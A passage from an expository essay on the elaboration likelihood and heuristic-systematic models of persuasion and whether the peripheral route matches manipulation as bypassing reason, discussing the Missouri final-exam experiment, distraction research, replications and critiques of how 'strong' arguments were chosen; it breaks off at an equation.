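# Central and peripheral routes to persuasion, and whether they show when influence bypasses reason

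## The two routes and the claim that manipulation bypasses reason

Social psychologists who study persuasion ask how messages change attitudes, which are a person's general evaluations of things, people or issues, usually measured on a rating scale. Much of their work since about 1980 relies on a distinction between two routes to attitude change. On the central route, the change results mostly from thinking about the arguments. On the peripheral route, it results mostly from a cue, such as the speaker's title, and the person does not scrutinise the arguments. Philosophers who write about manipulation often draw a similar distinction between influence that engages a person's capacity to weigh reasons and influence that bypasses it. On one view, manipulation is influence that bypasses this capacity. If that view is right and the two distinctions coincide, experiments on persuasion are also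 experiments on manipulation.

Suppose a treasury secretary recommends a tax reform and gives three reasons. One reader works out her own taxes under the new rules, asks a tax lawyer about the second reason, and weighs the costs to the country against the gains. Another sees who is speaking and assumes that a treasury secretary knows about tax. Both end up in favour, and may give the reform the same rating. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) use a tax proposal of this kind to introduce their theory in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They add a reader who rejects the plan because he rejects every tax increase, and so thinks about it as little as the reader who trusts the secretary. They also allow that a strongly pleasant or unpleasant event that happens to accompany the message could change a person's attitude without his noticing.

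### The elaboration likelihood model

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) because the findings of previous decades conflicted. Nearly every variable that researchers had studied increased persuasion in some experiments, made no difference in others and reduced it in still others. Even expert speakers sometimes persuaded people better than non-experts, sometimes no better, and sometimes worse. Some attitude changes also lasted much longer than others, and Petty and Cacioppo trace the model to their attempt to explain that difference. On their reading of the literature, lasting changes tended to follow careful thought about the merits of a proposal, while changes that faded tended to follow a simple cue.

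The leading theory of the time, the cognitive response approach, also had a gap. It explained persuasion by the thoughts that a message prompts, so it made persuasion seem unlikely when people were hardly thinking. Yet many experiments had changed attitudes under those conditions. In *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, Petty and Briñol describe the ELM as correcting this gap.

The model has seven postulates. In plain words they are:

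1. People want their attitudes to be correct. (Correct by their own standards, since Petty and Cacioppo do not think that an attitude can be correct in an absolute sense.)
2. People differ, and situations differ, in how much elaboration a message gets and of what kind. Elaboration is how far a person thinks about the information relevant to the issue, including the arguments in the message.
3. Any feature of a message or its setting can affect attitudes in three ways: as an argument, as a peripheral cue, or by changing how much people think or which way their thoughts lean.
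4. Some features raise or lower scrutiny in an even-handed way. More scrutiny of this sort makes the strengths of cogent arguments and the flaws of specious ones easier to see.
5. Other features tilt the thinking, so that favourable thoughts come more easily than unfavourable ones, or the reverse.
6. When people are less motivated or less able to think about the arguments, cues matter more. When they scrutinise the arguments more, cues matter less.
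7. Attitude changes that come mostly from thinking about arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to opposing messages than changes that come mostly from cues.

How much a person elaborates depends on motivation and ability, and the central route needs both. Motivation rises when the issue affects the person, and it is higher in people who enjoy thinking (a trait psychologists call "need for cognition"). Ability depends on such things as knowledge of the topic, how easy the message is to follow, and the absence of distraction. Experimenters have distracted people with static on the recording or a bank of flashing lights to watch. A reader who cares a great deal about the tax reform but cannot follow the economics may have to rely on the secretary's title instead of judging the reasons herself.

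According to the model, an expert's title should sway people who are not examining the arguments and have much less effect on people who are. As O'Keefe points out in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, this would explain why experiments that differed in how much their subjects were thinking got different results about the influence of expertise.

Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the third postulate with an invented cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty who worries about his health may study the reasons. A teenager who smokes to impress his friends may study the picture, which works as an argument for him because he cares about the brand's image. A teenager who does not smoke may merely notice that there are many reasons, and an older non-smoker may merely like the scenery.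 In the ELM, an argument is any information that lets a person judge what is being promoted on the points that matter to that person, so the same words or pictures can be an argument for one reader and a cue for another.

In the model, elaboration is a continuum. It runs from no thought about the issue to complete elaboration of every argument, with the results integrated into what the person already believes. The peripheral and central routes are names for what typically happens at the two ends. O'Keefe calls them "convenient idealized extremes" and expects some mixture of both processes in the middle, which is why the definitions include the word "mostly".

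The continuum represents how much people think about the merits of the arguments, not how much mental effort they make in general. Petty and Cacioppo describe a listener who works out that a speaker is arguing against his own interests, concludes that the speaker must be honest, and accepts what he says. This takes some thinking, but they still place it on the peripheral route because none of the thinking is about the merits of the arguments.

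### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar theory, and Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credited the two models with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their day. Chaiken (1980) distinguished a systematic view of persuasion, in which people work through the content of a message, from a heuristic view, in which they make little effort and may rely on something more accessible, such as who the speaker is. In the later heuristic-systematic model (HSM), a cue works by calling up a heuristic, a rule of thumb learned from experience, such as "experts know best" or "if most people agree, they are probably right."

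In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) write that people prefer to reach a judgement with less effort but also want a certain degree of confidence in it. Under the HSM's sufficiency principle, they process information until they are as confident as they want to be. If the secretary's title makes a reader sure enough about the tax reform, she stops there. If the reform might double her own tax bill, she will want to be surer than a title can make her, and she will go on to the three reasons if she has the time and the knowledge.

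A gap in confidence can also open when something makes a person less sure than she was. Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) tested this by varying whether the task was important and whether the message fitted the cue that came with it. People with an important task processed the message systematically whether or not it fitted the cue, while people with an unimportant task did so only when the two conflicted. The sufficiency principle predicts this result, which would be hard to explain if only the importance of the issue drove thinking.

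The models differ mainly in what happens when someone both thinks hard and notices a cue. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write that the ELM treats its routes as mutually exclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Petty and Cacioppo's text, which describes a continuum and says cues become "relatively less important" as scrutiny rises. O'Keefe describes the contrast more exactly: in the ELM, the influence of cues falls as elaboration grows, while in the HSM the two kinds of processing can occur together and combine. They can combine in three ways. If the secretary's reasons are good, her title may add to their persuasive effect. If the reasons are poor, a careful reader's judgment of them may cancel the title's effect. If the reasons are ambiguous, the title may lead the reader to expect good arguments and so to read them generously. The ELM also allows for the third case, under its fifth postulate,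 but the first, additive case distinguishes the HSM.

### How researchers tell the routes apart

Because a rating of the tax reform does not show how the reader reached it, researchers use thought listing. They ask people to write down what they thought while reading the message, then score each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. The number of thoughts about the issue indicates how much a person elaborated, and the balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts indicates the direction of that elaboration. Researchers can then test statistically whether a feature of the message changed attitudes through these thoughts. If a speaker's credentials shift the ratings and the thoughts do not account for the shift, researchers conclude that the credentials worked directly, as a cue.

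Chaiken's first experiment shows how the inference goes. Undergraduates read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or disparaged undergraduates, and who then argued for a change such as a move from semesters to trimesters, with either two arguments or six. Some of the students expected to discuss the same issue at a later session, and the others expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected the same issue changed their attitudes more after six arguments than after two, and it made no difference to them whether the administrator was likeable. For the others likeability mattered and the arguments did not. The first group also recalled more of the arguments and reported more thoughts about the issue, which is the evidence that they had processed the message systematically. (Six against two is a slightly awkward measure of strength, because a large number of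 arguments can itself act as a cue. But the students who were thinking less did not respond to the number.)

Counting thoughts has limits. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (1996), which Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, people read a balanced essay before discussing its topic with a partner whose opinion they already knew. Some had first read stories that made them think about getting along with others, and some had read stories about reaching a valid opinion. Both groups listed the same number of relevant thoughts, but the people who wanted to get along moved much closer to their partner's view. So people can do the same amount of thinking and reach quite different opinions. Scoring a thought as "favourable" also records only its direction, so a sound inference in favour of the trimester system counts the same as a silly one.

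### Manipulation as bypassing reason

On one philosophical view, manipulation changes what someone believes, wants or does by a process that does not engage their capacity to weigh reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives two grounds for the view's appeal. First, manipulation differs from rational persuasion, so it is natural to think that it must bypass the target's rational capacities. Second, the clearest imaginable cases of bypassing look like manipulation. If a subliminal message could make people drink a cola (it probably cannot), most of us would call that manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) hold a version of the view on which manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Joseph Raz writes, more loosely, that manipulation does not interfere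 with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Critics reply, among other things, that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative and very easy to notice.

Bypassing reason, or influencing people without their weighing reasons, resembles the peripheral route, in which people are persuaded without scrutinising the arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects many hidden influences with mental processes that are fast, automatic and closed to introspection. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe heuristic processing as relatively automatic and say that heuristics can shape a judgement without the person's intention or awareness. At the other end of the continuum, O'Keefe finds the experiments reassuring for anyone who cares about good argument, because they seem to show that people who think carefully are swayed more by the better arguments.

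### Five claims that a full match would need

The psychological distinction between the two routes matches the philosophical distinction between engaging and bypassing reason only if people reason at the central end of the continuum and their reason is bypassed at the peripheral end. The signs researchers use to recognise the routes must also be signs of reasoning or of its absence. Together, these conditions amount to five claims.

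1. Careful processing is reasoning. A person who elaborates at length would have to be weighing the arguments as reasons and letting their merits settle the matter. Petty and Cacioppo do not promise this. They compare the careful reader to a student who has studied hard for an exam and relates every question to what he knows, and they add that his attempts to do so need not be logical. The claim would fail if something other than the arguments often steered careful thought.

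2. Reliance on cues bypasses reason. The reader who trusts the treasury secretary's title would have to be changing her mind by a process in which her capacity to weigh reasons plays no part. Chaiken, for her part, meant both of her modes to serve the aim of an accurate judgement, and did not want to call one rational and the other irrational.

3. The "strong" arguments in the experiments are good reasons. The evidence that careful thinkers respond to reasons is that strong arguments persuade them and weak ones do not. It is only as good as the label "strong", which researchers usually assign by the reactions of test readers.

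4. Lasting change is a sign of reasoning. If the seventh postulate holds, and if careful processing is reasoning, then an attitude that survives for months probably came from reasons. A follow-up survey could then stand in for a look at what people were thinking. The inference weakens if cues can also produce lasting attitudes, and Petty and Cacioppo allow that they may, given enough repetition.

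5. The type of message reveals the route. An observer would be able to read a message, mark the facts and arguments in it as central and the appeals to authority or feeling as peripheral, and so know how it persuaded people without studying them at all. For that to work, a given piece of content has to do the same job for nearly everyone who reads it, which the mountains and the twenty reasons in the cigarette advertisement do not.

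## The final-exam experiments: when people weigh arguments and when they follow cues

If people weigh arguments at one end of the continuum and follow cues at the other, moving them along it should strengthen one influence and weaken the other. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, looked for this pattern in 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. Each student listened over headphones to a speech arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The researchers told the students that a new chancellor was collecting ideas for changes, that the campus radio station might broadcast the speeches, and that the psychology department was helping to rate their broadcast quality. They then asked what the students themselves thought of the exam, on the pretext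 that their opinions might affect the ratings.

Half the students read that the changes would take effect the following year, so they would face the exam themselves, and the other half read that the changes would take effect in ten years. Half heard eight strong arguments, such as the claim that exams of this kind had reversed a fall in achievement-test scores at other universities. The rest heard eight weak ones, such as the story of a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Petty and colleagues had sorted the arguments by the thoughts they prompted in test readers. Finally, all the students heard the same man's voice, but half were told that the speech came from a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a report by a local high school class.

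Crossing the three variables gives eight conditions, with about eighteen students in each. The table shows the average attitude to the exam in each condition, in standard scores. Zero is roughly the average for everyone in the study, and one point is roughly one standard deviation.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong arguments, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
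| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, students given strong arguments were about 1.1 points more favorable to it than students given weak ones, averaged over the two sources. Students who were told the arguments came from the Carnegie Commission were only about 0.1 points more favorable than those who were told they came from the high-school class. When the exam was ten years away, the gap between strong and weak arguments shrank to about 0.3 points, and the gap between the sources grew to about 0.7. The change for arguments was statistically significant (F = 6.05, p < .02), and the change for sources only just reached significance (F = 3.92, p < .05).

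As a baseline, Petty and colleagues also surveyed eighteen students who had heard no speech, and their average was −0.18. Only two of the eight groups that heard a speech differed reliably from this baseline, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam a year away. In the groups told the exam was ten years away, the gap between the sources seems to have come partly from students agreeing more than the baseline when the source was the Carnegie Commission, and partly from students agreeing less when it was the high-school class, though neither difference was reliable by itself.

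### Why the interaction counts as a switch

In statistics, two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Petty and colleagues interpret the two interactions here as a shift between routes, based on what a student would have to do for each variable to affect her.

Both speeches contained eight arguments and were the same length, and test readers found them equally easy to follow. A student who didn't think about the content would have had almost no way to tell them apart. So if strong arguments persuade a group more than weak ones do, some of its members must have thought about the content, and the size of the difference can be used to measure how much the group scrutinized the arguments. The source can persuade a student without this scrutiny, because she can hear that a Princeton professor backs the exam, decide that it is probably a good idea and stop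 listening. If the source makes a large difference to a group and the arguments make a small one, many of its members probably formed their opinions without weighing the arguments.

The next-year and ten-year students heard the same recordings and read the same descriptions of the source. Only the exam date differed, so it must have changed what they did with the information, not just how easily they were persuaded. Bringing the exam closer raised agreement with the strong speech by about half a point and lowered agreement with the weak speech by about 0.3. If students had just become more stubborn about an exam they might have to sit, agreement with both speeches would have fallen.

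Better memory does not explain the result either. The next-year students recalled no more of the arguments than the ten-year students, and students who recalled more were not noticeably more persuaded. This suggests the two groups differed in how they evaluated the arguments.

Petty and colleagues suggest two reasons why a closer date might have this effect. A correct opinion matters more to people who will have to live with the outcome, so they have more reason to examine the arguments. People may also have a richer framework of knowledge about things that concern them, which would make the arguments easier to examine. Petty and colleagues think the first reason probably explains most of the effect here, since both groups knew equally little about the exam beforehand.

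Experiments with different materials gave similar results. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed students a magazine advertisement in which either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed the product. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who were highly involved with the product, and the endorser had more effect on those who were less involved. In a second experiment, Chaiken compared one argument from a likeable speaker with five from an unlikeable one. Students with little at stake changed their opinions more after the likeable speaker's single argument, while those with more at stake changed theirs slightly more after the unlikeable speaker's five.

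*Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* describes two experiments with a cue that has even less to do with the merits. People watched a conversation in which one of the two speakers was visually more prominent. Viewers with a stake in the issue gave ratings that reflected the arguments, whichever speaker stood out, while the others answered without much thought. Visual prominence comes closer to what philosophers mean by bypassing reason because it is no evidence for a speaker's position, whereas a Princeton professor's support is at least some evidence that an exam is a good idea.

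### Problems with reading the numbers this way

The table does not quite support the common claim in popular summaries that the ten-year students ignored the arguments. When the speech came from the high-school class, those who heard strong arguments scored half a point higher than those who heard weak ones (−0.12 against −0.64). That gap is as large as the advantage the Carnegie name gave to the strong speech. With so few students in each group, it could just as easily be chance as a real effect. The safest reading is that the date changed the balance between arguments and source, as one would expect if the two routes form a continuum.

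Cue and argument were also hard to separate. After the speech, Petty and colleagues asked students to rate, on an 11-point scale, how qualified its author was to speak on the topic. The average was 6.8 among students who believed the Carnegie Commission was behind the speech and 5.7 among those who believed it came from the high-school class. But it was 7.6 among students who heard the strong arguments and 4.9 among those who heard the weak ones. The arguments therefore affected how expert the author seemed more than the official description did, and some students presumably judged the source by the quality of the arguments.

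Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an online reference article, raises a more general objection. Researchers rarely measure elaboration directly. They infer it from the effect of argument strength, then use it to explain that same effect. The Missouri experiment is open to this objection because the students listed the arguments they remembered, not the thoughts they had while listening. An earlier experiment, by Petty and Cacioppo in 1979, partly answers it. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, report that greater relevance in that study led students to produce more favourable thoughts about strong arguments and more unfavourable thoughts about weak ones. These thoughts are evidence of elaboration separate from the attitudes themselves, although they depend on what people were able and willing to write down.

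Kruglanski and Thompson raised a different difficulty in 1999. In many ELM experiments the arguments were long and complicated, while the cues were short and simple. In the Missouri experiment, for example, the source took a line or two to describe, but the case for the exam took eight developed arguments. So perhaps motivated people use information that is hard to process and unmotivated people use information that is easy, whether or not it is an argument. Making the cue hard to process can separate the two possibilities. According to Simply Psychology, Kruglanski and Thompson argue that when an expert's credentials are presented in a résumé several pages long, the expertise sways only the people who are thinking hard.

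Kruglanski and Thompson conclude that all persuasion works by a single process, if-then reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. Someone who hears of the Princeton professor reasons that if an expert supports the exam, it is probably a good idea, just as someone who hears about test scores reasons that if exams raise scores, the university should have them. Defenders of the ELM reply, in line with its third postulate, that a tired patient may accept a doctor's title without thinking further, while a patient facing major surgery looks closely into the same doctor's credentials. But in saying this they concede that looking into a source can be careful thinking about something that matters. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, the students who were told the exam was ten years away were still reasoning, only from less evidence, and relying on cues does not bypass reason in cases like theirs.

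### Distraction, load and time

Experimenters often use distraction to change how much people are able to think about a message, whereas relevance changes how much they want to. Older research had suggested that distraction could make people agree more with a message, which is odd if persuasion depends on taking the message in. *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976) compared two explanations. The first, effort justification, is that people who have to work to hear a message value it more to justify the effort. The second, thought disruption, is that distraction interrupts what listeners would otherwise have been thinking.

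The two explanations make different predictions about strong arguments. If people justify their effort, distraction should raise agreement whether the arguments are strong or weak. If distraction disrupts thoughts, its effect should depend on which thoughts it disrupts. Listeners normally think of objections to weak arguments and have favourable thoughts about strong ones, so distraction should increase agreement with weak arguments and reduce agreement with strong ones. Petty, Wells and Brock found both effects, as the disruption explanation predicts.

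Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, a textbook figure, illustrates the result with a proposed cut in tuition fees. Mildly distracted people agreed with the cut more when the arguments were strong, and disagreed when they were weak. For heavily distracted people, the strength of the arguments made no difference. The caption describes this as a switch to the peripheral route, which slightly overstates the result. When argument strength stops mattering, central processing has broken down, but that doesn't show that people are following a cue instead. Showing that would require a cue whose influence grows as the distraction gets worse.

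In later experiments on distraction, mood acted as such a cue. People who were distracted from the content of a message about a behaviour relied more on their current mood when forming an attitude to it. Their attitudes then influenced how likely and how desirable they thought the behaviour's consequences would be. If asked why they were in favour, they could have cited good consequences, but their belief in those consequences came partly from the attitude and so could not fully explain it. When they had more time to think, argument strength affected their attitudes again and mood mattered less, so the distraction had not permanently changed what they found convincing.

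Motivation and ability also differ in how far they involve the listener's own choices. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, motivational variables affect a person's fairly conscious intentions and goals in processing a message, while ability variables can change how much she scrutinises it without any such intention. A student who learns that the exam is ten years off can decide that the message is not worth much thought, whereas a listener with lights flashing in front of her may be trying as hard as she can to follow it.

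Overload can also come from the message itself. Simply Psychology gives the example of an expert witness whose jargon the jurors can't follow, so they go by her credentials or confidence.

Some persuasive devices make one audience scrutinize a message more and another scrutinize it less. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment on rhetorical questions by Petty, Cacioppo and Martin Heesacker. Putting points as questions made listeners think more about the message when the issue mattered little to them, but disrupted their thinking when the issue mattered to them and they were already thinking. So an observer could not tell from the wording alone whether a speaker's questions would encourage thought or interfere with it.

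### When the issue touches a person's values

The exam mattered to the Missouri students because it might affect whether they got their degrees. People can also care about an issue, such as abortion or arms control, because of their values, and Johnson and Eagly found that this kind of involvement works differently. They combined 38 studies and sorted them by whether the issue was relevant to outcomes people wanted for themselves, values they held, or the impression they would make on others. The table gives the difference in persuasion between more and less involved people, in standard deviations. A positive number means the more involved people moved further towards the message.

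| What the issue was relevant to | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal outcomes | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Values | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Impression on others | −0.17 | −0.17 |

For personal outcomes, the results matched the Missouri pattern, with involvement making strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. The result for weak arguments was less consistent, and Johnson and Eagly had to leave out four of the seventeen effects before the rest were consistent. When values were involved, more involved people were persuaded less by both strong and weak arguments. The quality of the arguments still mattered, since involvement reduced persuasion about half as much when they were strong as when they were weak. But a strong argument that would persuade a student worried about her degree may do little to persuade someone who feels that her principles are at stake.

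Other differences between the studies may explain some of this. In the studies of outcomes, experimenters told people that a proposal would or would not affect them. In most of the studies of values, researchers sorted people by their existing opinions on familiar topics. Some of the effect attributed to values in the table may therefore be due to knowledge. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, examines this possibility for personal outcomes. It calls the earlier results "somewhat unstable" and proposes that relevance to outcomes leads to even-handed thinking only when people know little about the topic beforehand. Its two experiments gave some support to the idea that such relevance produces unbiased processing.

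Johnson and Eagly base the last row of the table on only five studies. They suggest that people who expect to discuss an issue in front of others, as Chaiken's more involved students did, may study a message closely but still keep to a flexible, moderate position because it is socially safer. If so, people whose attitudes change only a little may still have thought carefully about the message.

### How well the pattern holds up

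The widest test of the argument-strength effect is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, which Christopher Carpenter published in 2015. According to Simply Psychology's summary, it combined 134 effects from experiments that compared strong with weak arguments under central and peripheral processing. Strong arguments had a larger advantage under central processing, as the ELM predicts. The advantage was smaller in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message. Ratings of the strength of the studies' inductions did not reliably predict the size of the effect, which is a little awkward for a theory that treats elaboration as a matter of degree.

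Pooling so many effects makes it unlikely that the basic pattern is a fluke of one laboratory. But most participants were students who read once about topics they had little interest in outside the study, and pooling doesn't correct that.

In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris reported a related finding, that argument strength matters more to people high in need for cognition, the trait of enjoying thinking. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, failed to reproduce this. Petty and Cacioppo replied that the repetition had several limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then tested some of these limitations and found the original pattern with a revised procedure, but not with the one Many Labs 3 used.

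In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) tested the revised procedure again with 1,219 people in nine places. (Charles Ebersole had also led Many Labs 3.) This time the pattern appeared, but it was much weaker than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had estimated. The interaction accounted for roughly 2.4 per cent of the variation in attitudes that the other variables left unexplained (f² = 0.025). The researchers could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one, but they still recommend using it with large samples. It remains uncertain why Many Labs 3 failed to find the pattern. The procedure may have been at fault, or the effect may be so small that even a well-run study will sometimes miss it.

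This is evidence about a personality trait and does not directly test the exam experiment, where the researchers decided who would find the exam relevant. But it is a reason to treat the Missouri figures with caution. With eighteen students in each group, only a large difference can reach statistical significance, so the results that do reach it will often overstate the true effect. Across the studies of personal outcomes that Johnson and Eagly averaged, involvement widened the gap between strong and weak arguments by a little under 0.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 points in Missouri. The scales are not quite the same, so the comparison is rough. The direction of the effect looks well established, but the effect is probably smaller than the original table suggests.

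### Lowering scrutiny on purpose

These findings suggest that a persuader with a good case should want an audience with something at stake and time to think. A persuader with a poor case may do better to distract people, bury the point in jargon or tell them that the matter will not affect them, and then put an impressive name on the proposal. In Missouri, the average attitude score for the weak speech with the Carnegie name rose from −0.38 to 0.25 when the exam was set ten years away, though the groups were too small for that difference to be reliable.

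Deliberate distraction fits the idea of manipulation as bypassing reason quite well. It can weaken a listener's scrutiny without her deciding to think less, which helps a persuader whose arguments would not have survived her attention. But because distraction disrupts thought, it also makes people less likely to accept a good argument, which is awkward for this view. Someone who uses distraction to block a sound case interferes with listeners' reasoning just as much, even if the listeners' beliefs don't change.

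Low relevance is a harder case. Petty and colleagues quote Norman Miller and his co-authors, who suggested that it may be irrational to scrutinise every opposing message one receives in a day, because doing so would leave too little attention for the rest of life. A student who defers to a national commission on a distant exam policy may be using her reason to decide where to spend her attention. If a persuader lied to her about when the policy starts, he certainly wronged her, but he gave her a false reason to stop thinking rather than preventing her from thinking.

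All these experiments measure how much a group's attitudes differ after strong and weak arguments. A group can show a large difference without much good reasoning. A student may warm to the exam because higher test scores sound pleasant, without asking whether exams caused them. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that argument quality in the ELM experiments mixes two components, strength and valence, so a "strong" argument may persuade partly because it promises something people like. Sensible reasoning can also produce no difference. A student who thinks, "A national commission has studied this and I haven't, so I'll go with its view," will give the same answer after either speech, and the group averages won't distinguish her from a student who stopped listening after hearing the word "Princeton."

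## The strong and weak exam arguments: what the experiments count as a good argument

When the exam was only a year away, the students in Missouri liked it far more after the strong speech than after the weak one. Petty and Cacioppo had selected the strong arguments by a pretest, not by whether they were good reasons. Unless those arguments were also good reasons, the result isn't evidence that careful listeners respond to good reasons.

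In a pretest, researchers tell a group of readers to think about candidate arguments, then collect their thoughts. They call the arguments strong if the thoughts are mostly favourable and weak if they are mostly unfavourable. Nobody has to check whether an argument supports its conclusion. O'Keefe quotes Petty and Cacioppo acknowledging that they "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious". The evidence need not be true either. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo note that experimenters can pick topics for which they can construct strong arguments, "even if that requires fabricating information". An invented statistic or a chatbot's false claim can therefore count as a strong argument, provided that readers react well to it.

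### Higher grades and more anxiety

The exam materials contain eighteen short arguments, nine strong and nine weak. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (Van Enschot, Hustinx and Hoeken, 2002) reprints and analyses the first strong one. The argument cites a five-year study of Duke University by a body called the National Scholarship Achievement Board. According to the study, undergraduates' average grades rose by 31 per cent after Duke introduced a comprehensive exam, while grades at comparable schools without the exam rose by only 8 per cent. The speaker concludes that the prospect of an exam makes students work harder and staff teach better, and that other universities could expect the same benefits.

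The comparison with other schools answers the objection that grades were going up everywhere, but it doesn't rule out some other change at Duke. If the university had cut its class sizes in the same five years, or its teachers had started to mark more generously, the figures could look the same even if the exam had done nothing. Van Enschot and colleagues also noted that, even if the exam did raise grades, students might just have stopped spending time on irrelevant subjects rather than worked harder.

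The first weak argument is that the exam would increase students' anxiety. Another is that it would bring more parental support. A listener doesn't need to understand cause and effect to see the problem with the anxiety argument. She can believe it entirely and like the exam less as a result.

### Is the finding true by definition?

O'Keefe objects that choosing arguments this way makes the main finding true by definition. If a strong argument is one that pleases people who think about it, it is no discovery that strong arguments persuade people who think. In a passage that Van Enschot and colleagues quote, he compares the finding to the news that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." He adds that no experiment could count against it, because if careful readers reacted the same way to strong and weak arguments, the researchers would conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments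 or had failed to make people think.

Defenders of the model can reply that the pretest establishes the strength of the arguments in one group, whose members are told to think about them. The experiment then tests different people, without those instructions, to find out when the difference in strength matters. The definition of a strong argument doesn't imply that it will lose most of its advantage when the exam is ten years away or the listener is distracted, so researchers had to find that out by experiment. A chemist can likewise use litmus paper to test an unknown liquid once she has seen the paper turn red in known acids, even if she doesn't know what makes a liquid acidic.

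This reply seems right as far as it goes. Areni argues similarly in *The Proposition-Probability Model of Argument Structure and Message Acceptance* that the pretest definition helped researchers identify when people scrutinise a message but was less useful for working out what makes an argument effective. In a later review, *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, he describes argument quality in this research as "an expedient methodological tool". The Missouri experiment can therefore still show when people think about a message. To know whether they were weighing good reasons, we would also have to know which features of the arguments they were reacting to.

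O'Keefe thinks it is obvious from reading the strong arguments that they are better by ordinary standards, rather than merely seeming better. Their evidence is more relevant, their sources are less biased, and the benefits they promise are more worth having. He calls this the most plausible hypothesis about why they persuade people. But the strong messages have all these advantages at once, so comparing them with the weak ones cannot show which advantages made them more persuasive. He also suspects that people notice some flaws and miss others. For instance, even when they are thinking carefully, they tend to give a single example too much weight compared with statistics.

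### Likelihood and desirability

Areni and Lutz tried to separate two of these features. If someone argues for the exam by pointing to a consequence it will have, the argument can fail because the consequence is unlikely or because it is not worth having. They called these two aspects argument strength and argument valence. Likelihood and desirability are clearer names, since "strong" already has another meaning in this research. The gap in the Duke argument concerns likelihood, and the problem with the anxiety argument is desirability.

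Areni and Lutz asked people to judge the consequences in Petty and Cacioppo's arguments on both desirability and likelihood. According to Van Enschot and colleagues, people found the consequences in the strong arguments more desirable than those in the weak ones, but no more likely. Areni and Lutz suggested that flaws in likelihood may take more motivation and ability to find. A reader can judge desirability just by knowing what she wants, but to judge likelihood she has to estimate probabilities and check whether the evidence is consistent.

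But there may have been no such flaws to find. Van Enschot and colleagues checked this with a method that does not depend on readers' reactions. The Dutch researchers Schellens and Verhoeven had drawn up a list of argument types, each with its own critical questions. For an argument that explains an effect by its cause, the questions include whether there is any reason to doubt the effect and whether another explanation is plausible. Two judges, one a lecturer in argumentation, used this list to analyse all eighteen arguments. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted for the arguments and the percentage that counted against them; the rest were neutral.

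| Answers to the critical questions | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the argument's favour, on likelihood | 54.8 | 35.3 |
| In the argument's favour, on desirability | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| Against the argument, on likelihood | 3.0 | 14.6 |
| Against the argument, on desirability | 0.0 | 10.7 |

The strong arguments were better on both counts. About a quarter of the answers went against the weak arguments, compared with about 3 per cent for the strong ones. There were only two judges, and others might have produced somewhat different percentages, but personal taste is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap also helps to explain what Areni and Lutz found. The weak arguments did have flaws in likelihood, but the people who rated them apparently didn't notice.

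### The Nijmegen experiment

If readers miss such flaws, removing or adding them should make little difference to how persuasive a text is. Van Enschot and colleagues tested this with sixty students at Nijmegen, who read a proposal for an oral final exam. Half read that the exam would start at their own university the following year, and the rest that it would start at the University of Leiden in about ten years. All the texts promised the same three benefits, so desirability stayed constant and only the evidence differed.

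| Promised benefit | Evidence in the strong version | Evidence in the weak version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average grades go up by 34 per cent | Grades rose at a university with the exam | The same, but tutorials replaced all lectures there in the same period |
| Teaching improves | The Ministry of Education confirms it | A teacher at Ghent University confirms it |
| Graduates earn higher starting salaries | Examples from the universities of Brussels and Leuven | One example, from a hotel and catering school in Brussels |

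The sentence about tutorials opens the same gap as in the Duke argument, only much wider. Areni's model of argument structure makes it possible to say how much the gap should matter. The model represents a reader's beliefs as probabilities:

p(claim) = p(claim | data) × p(data) + p(claim | not data) × p(not data)

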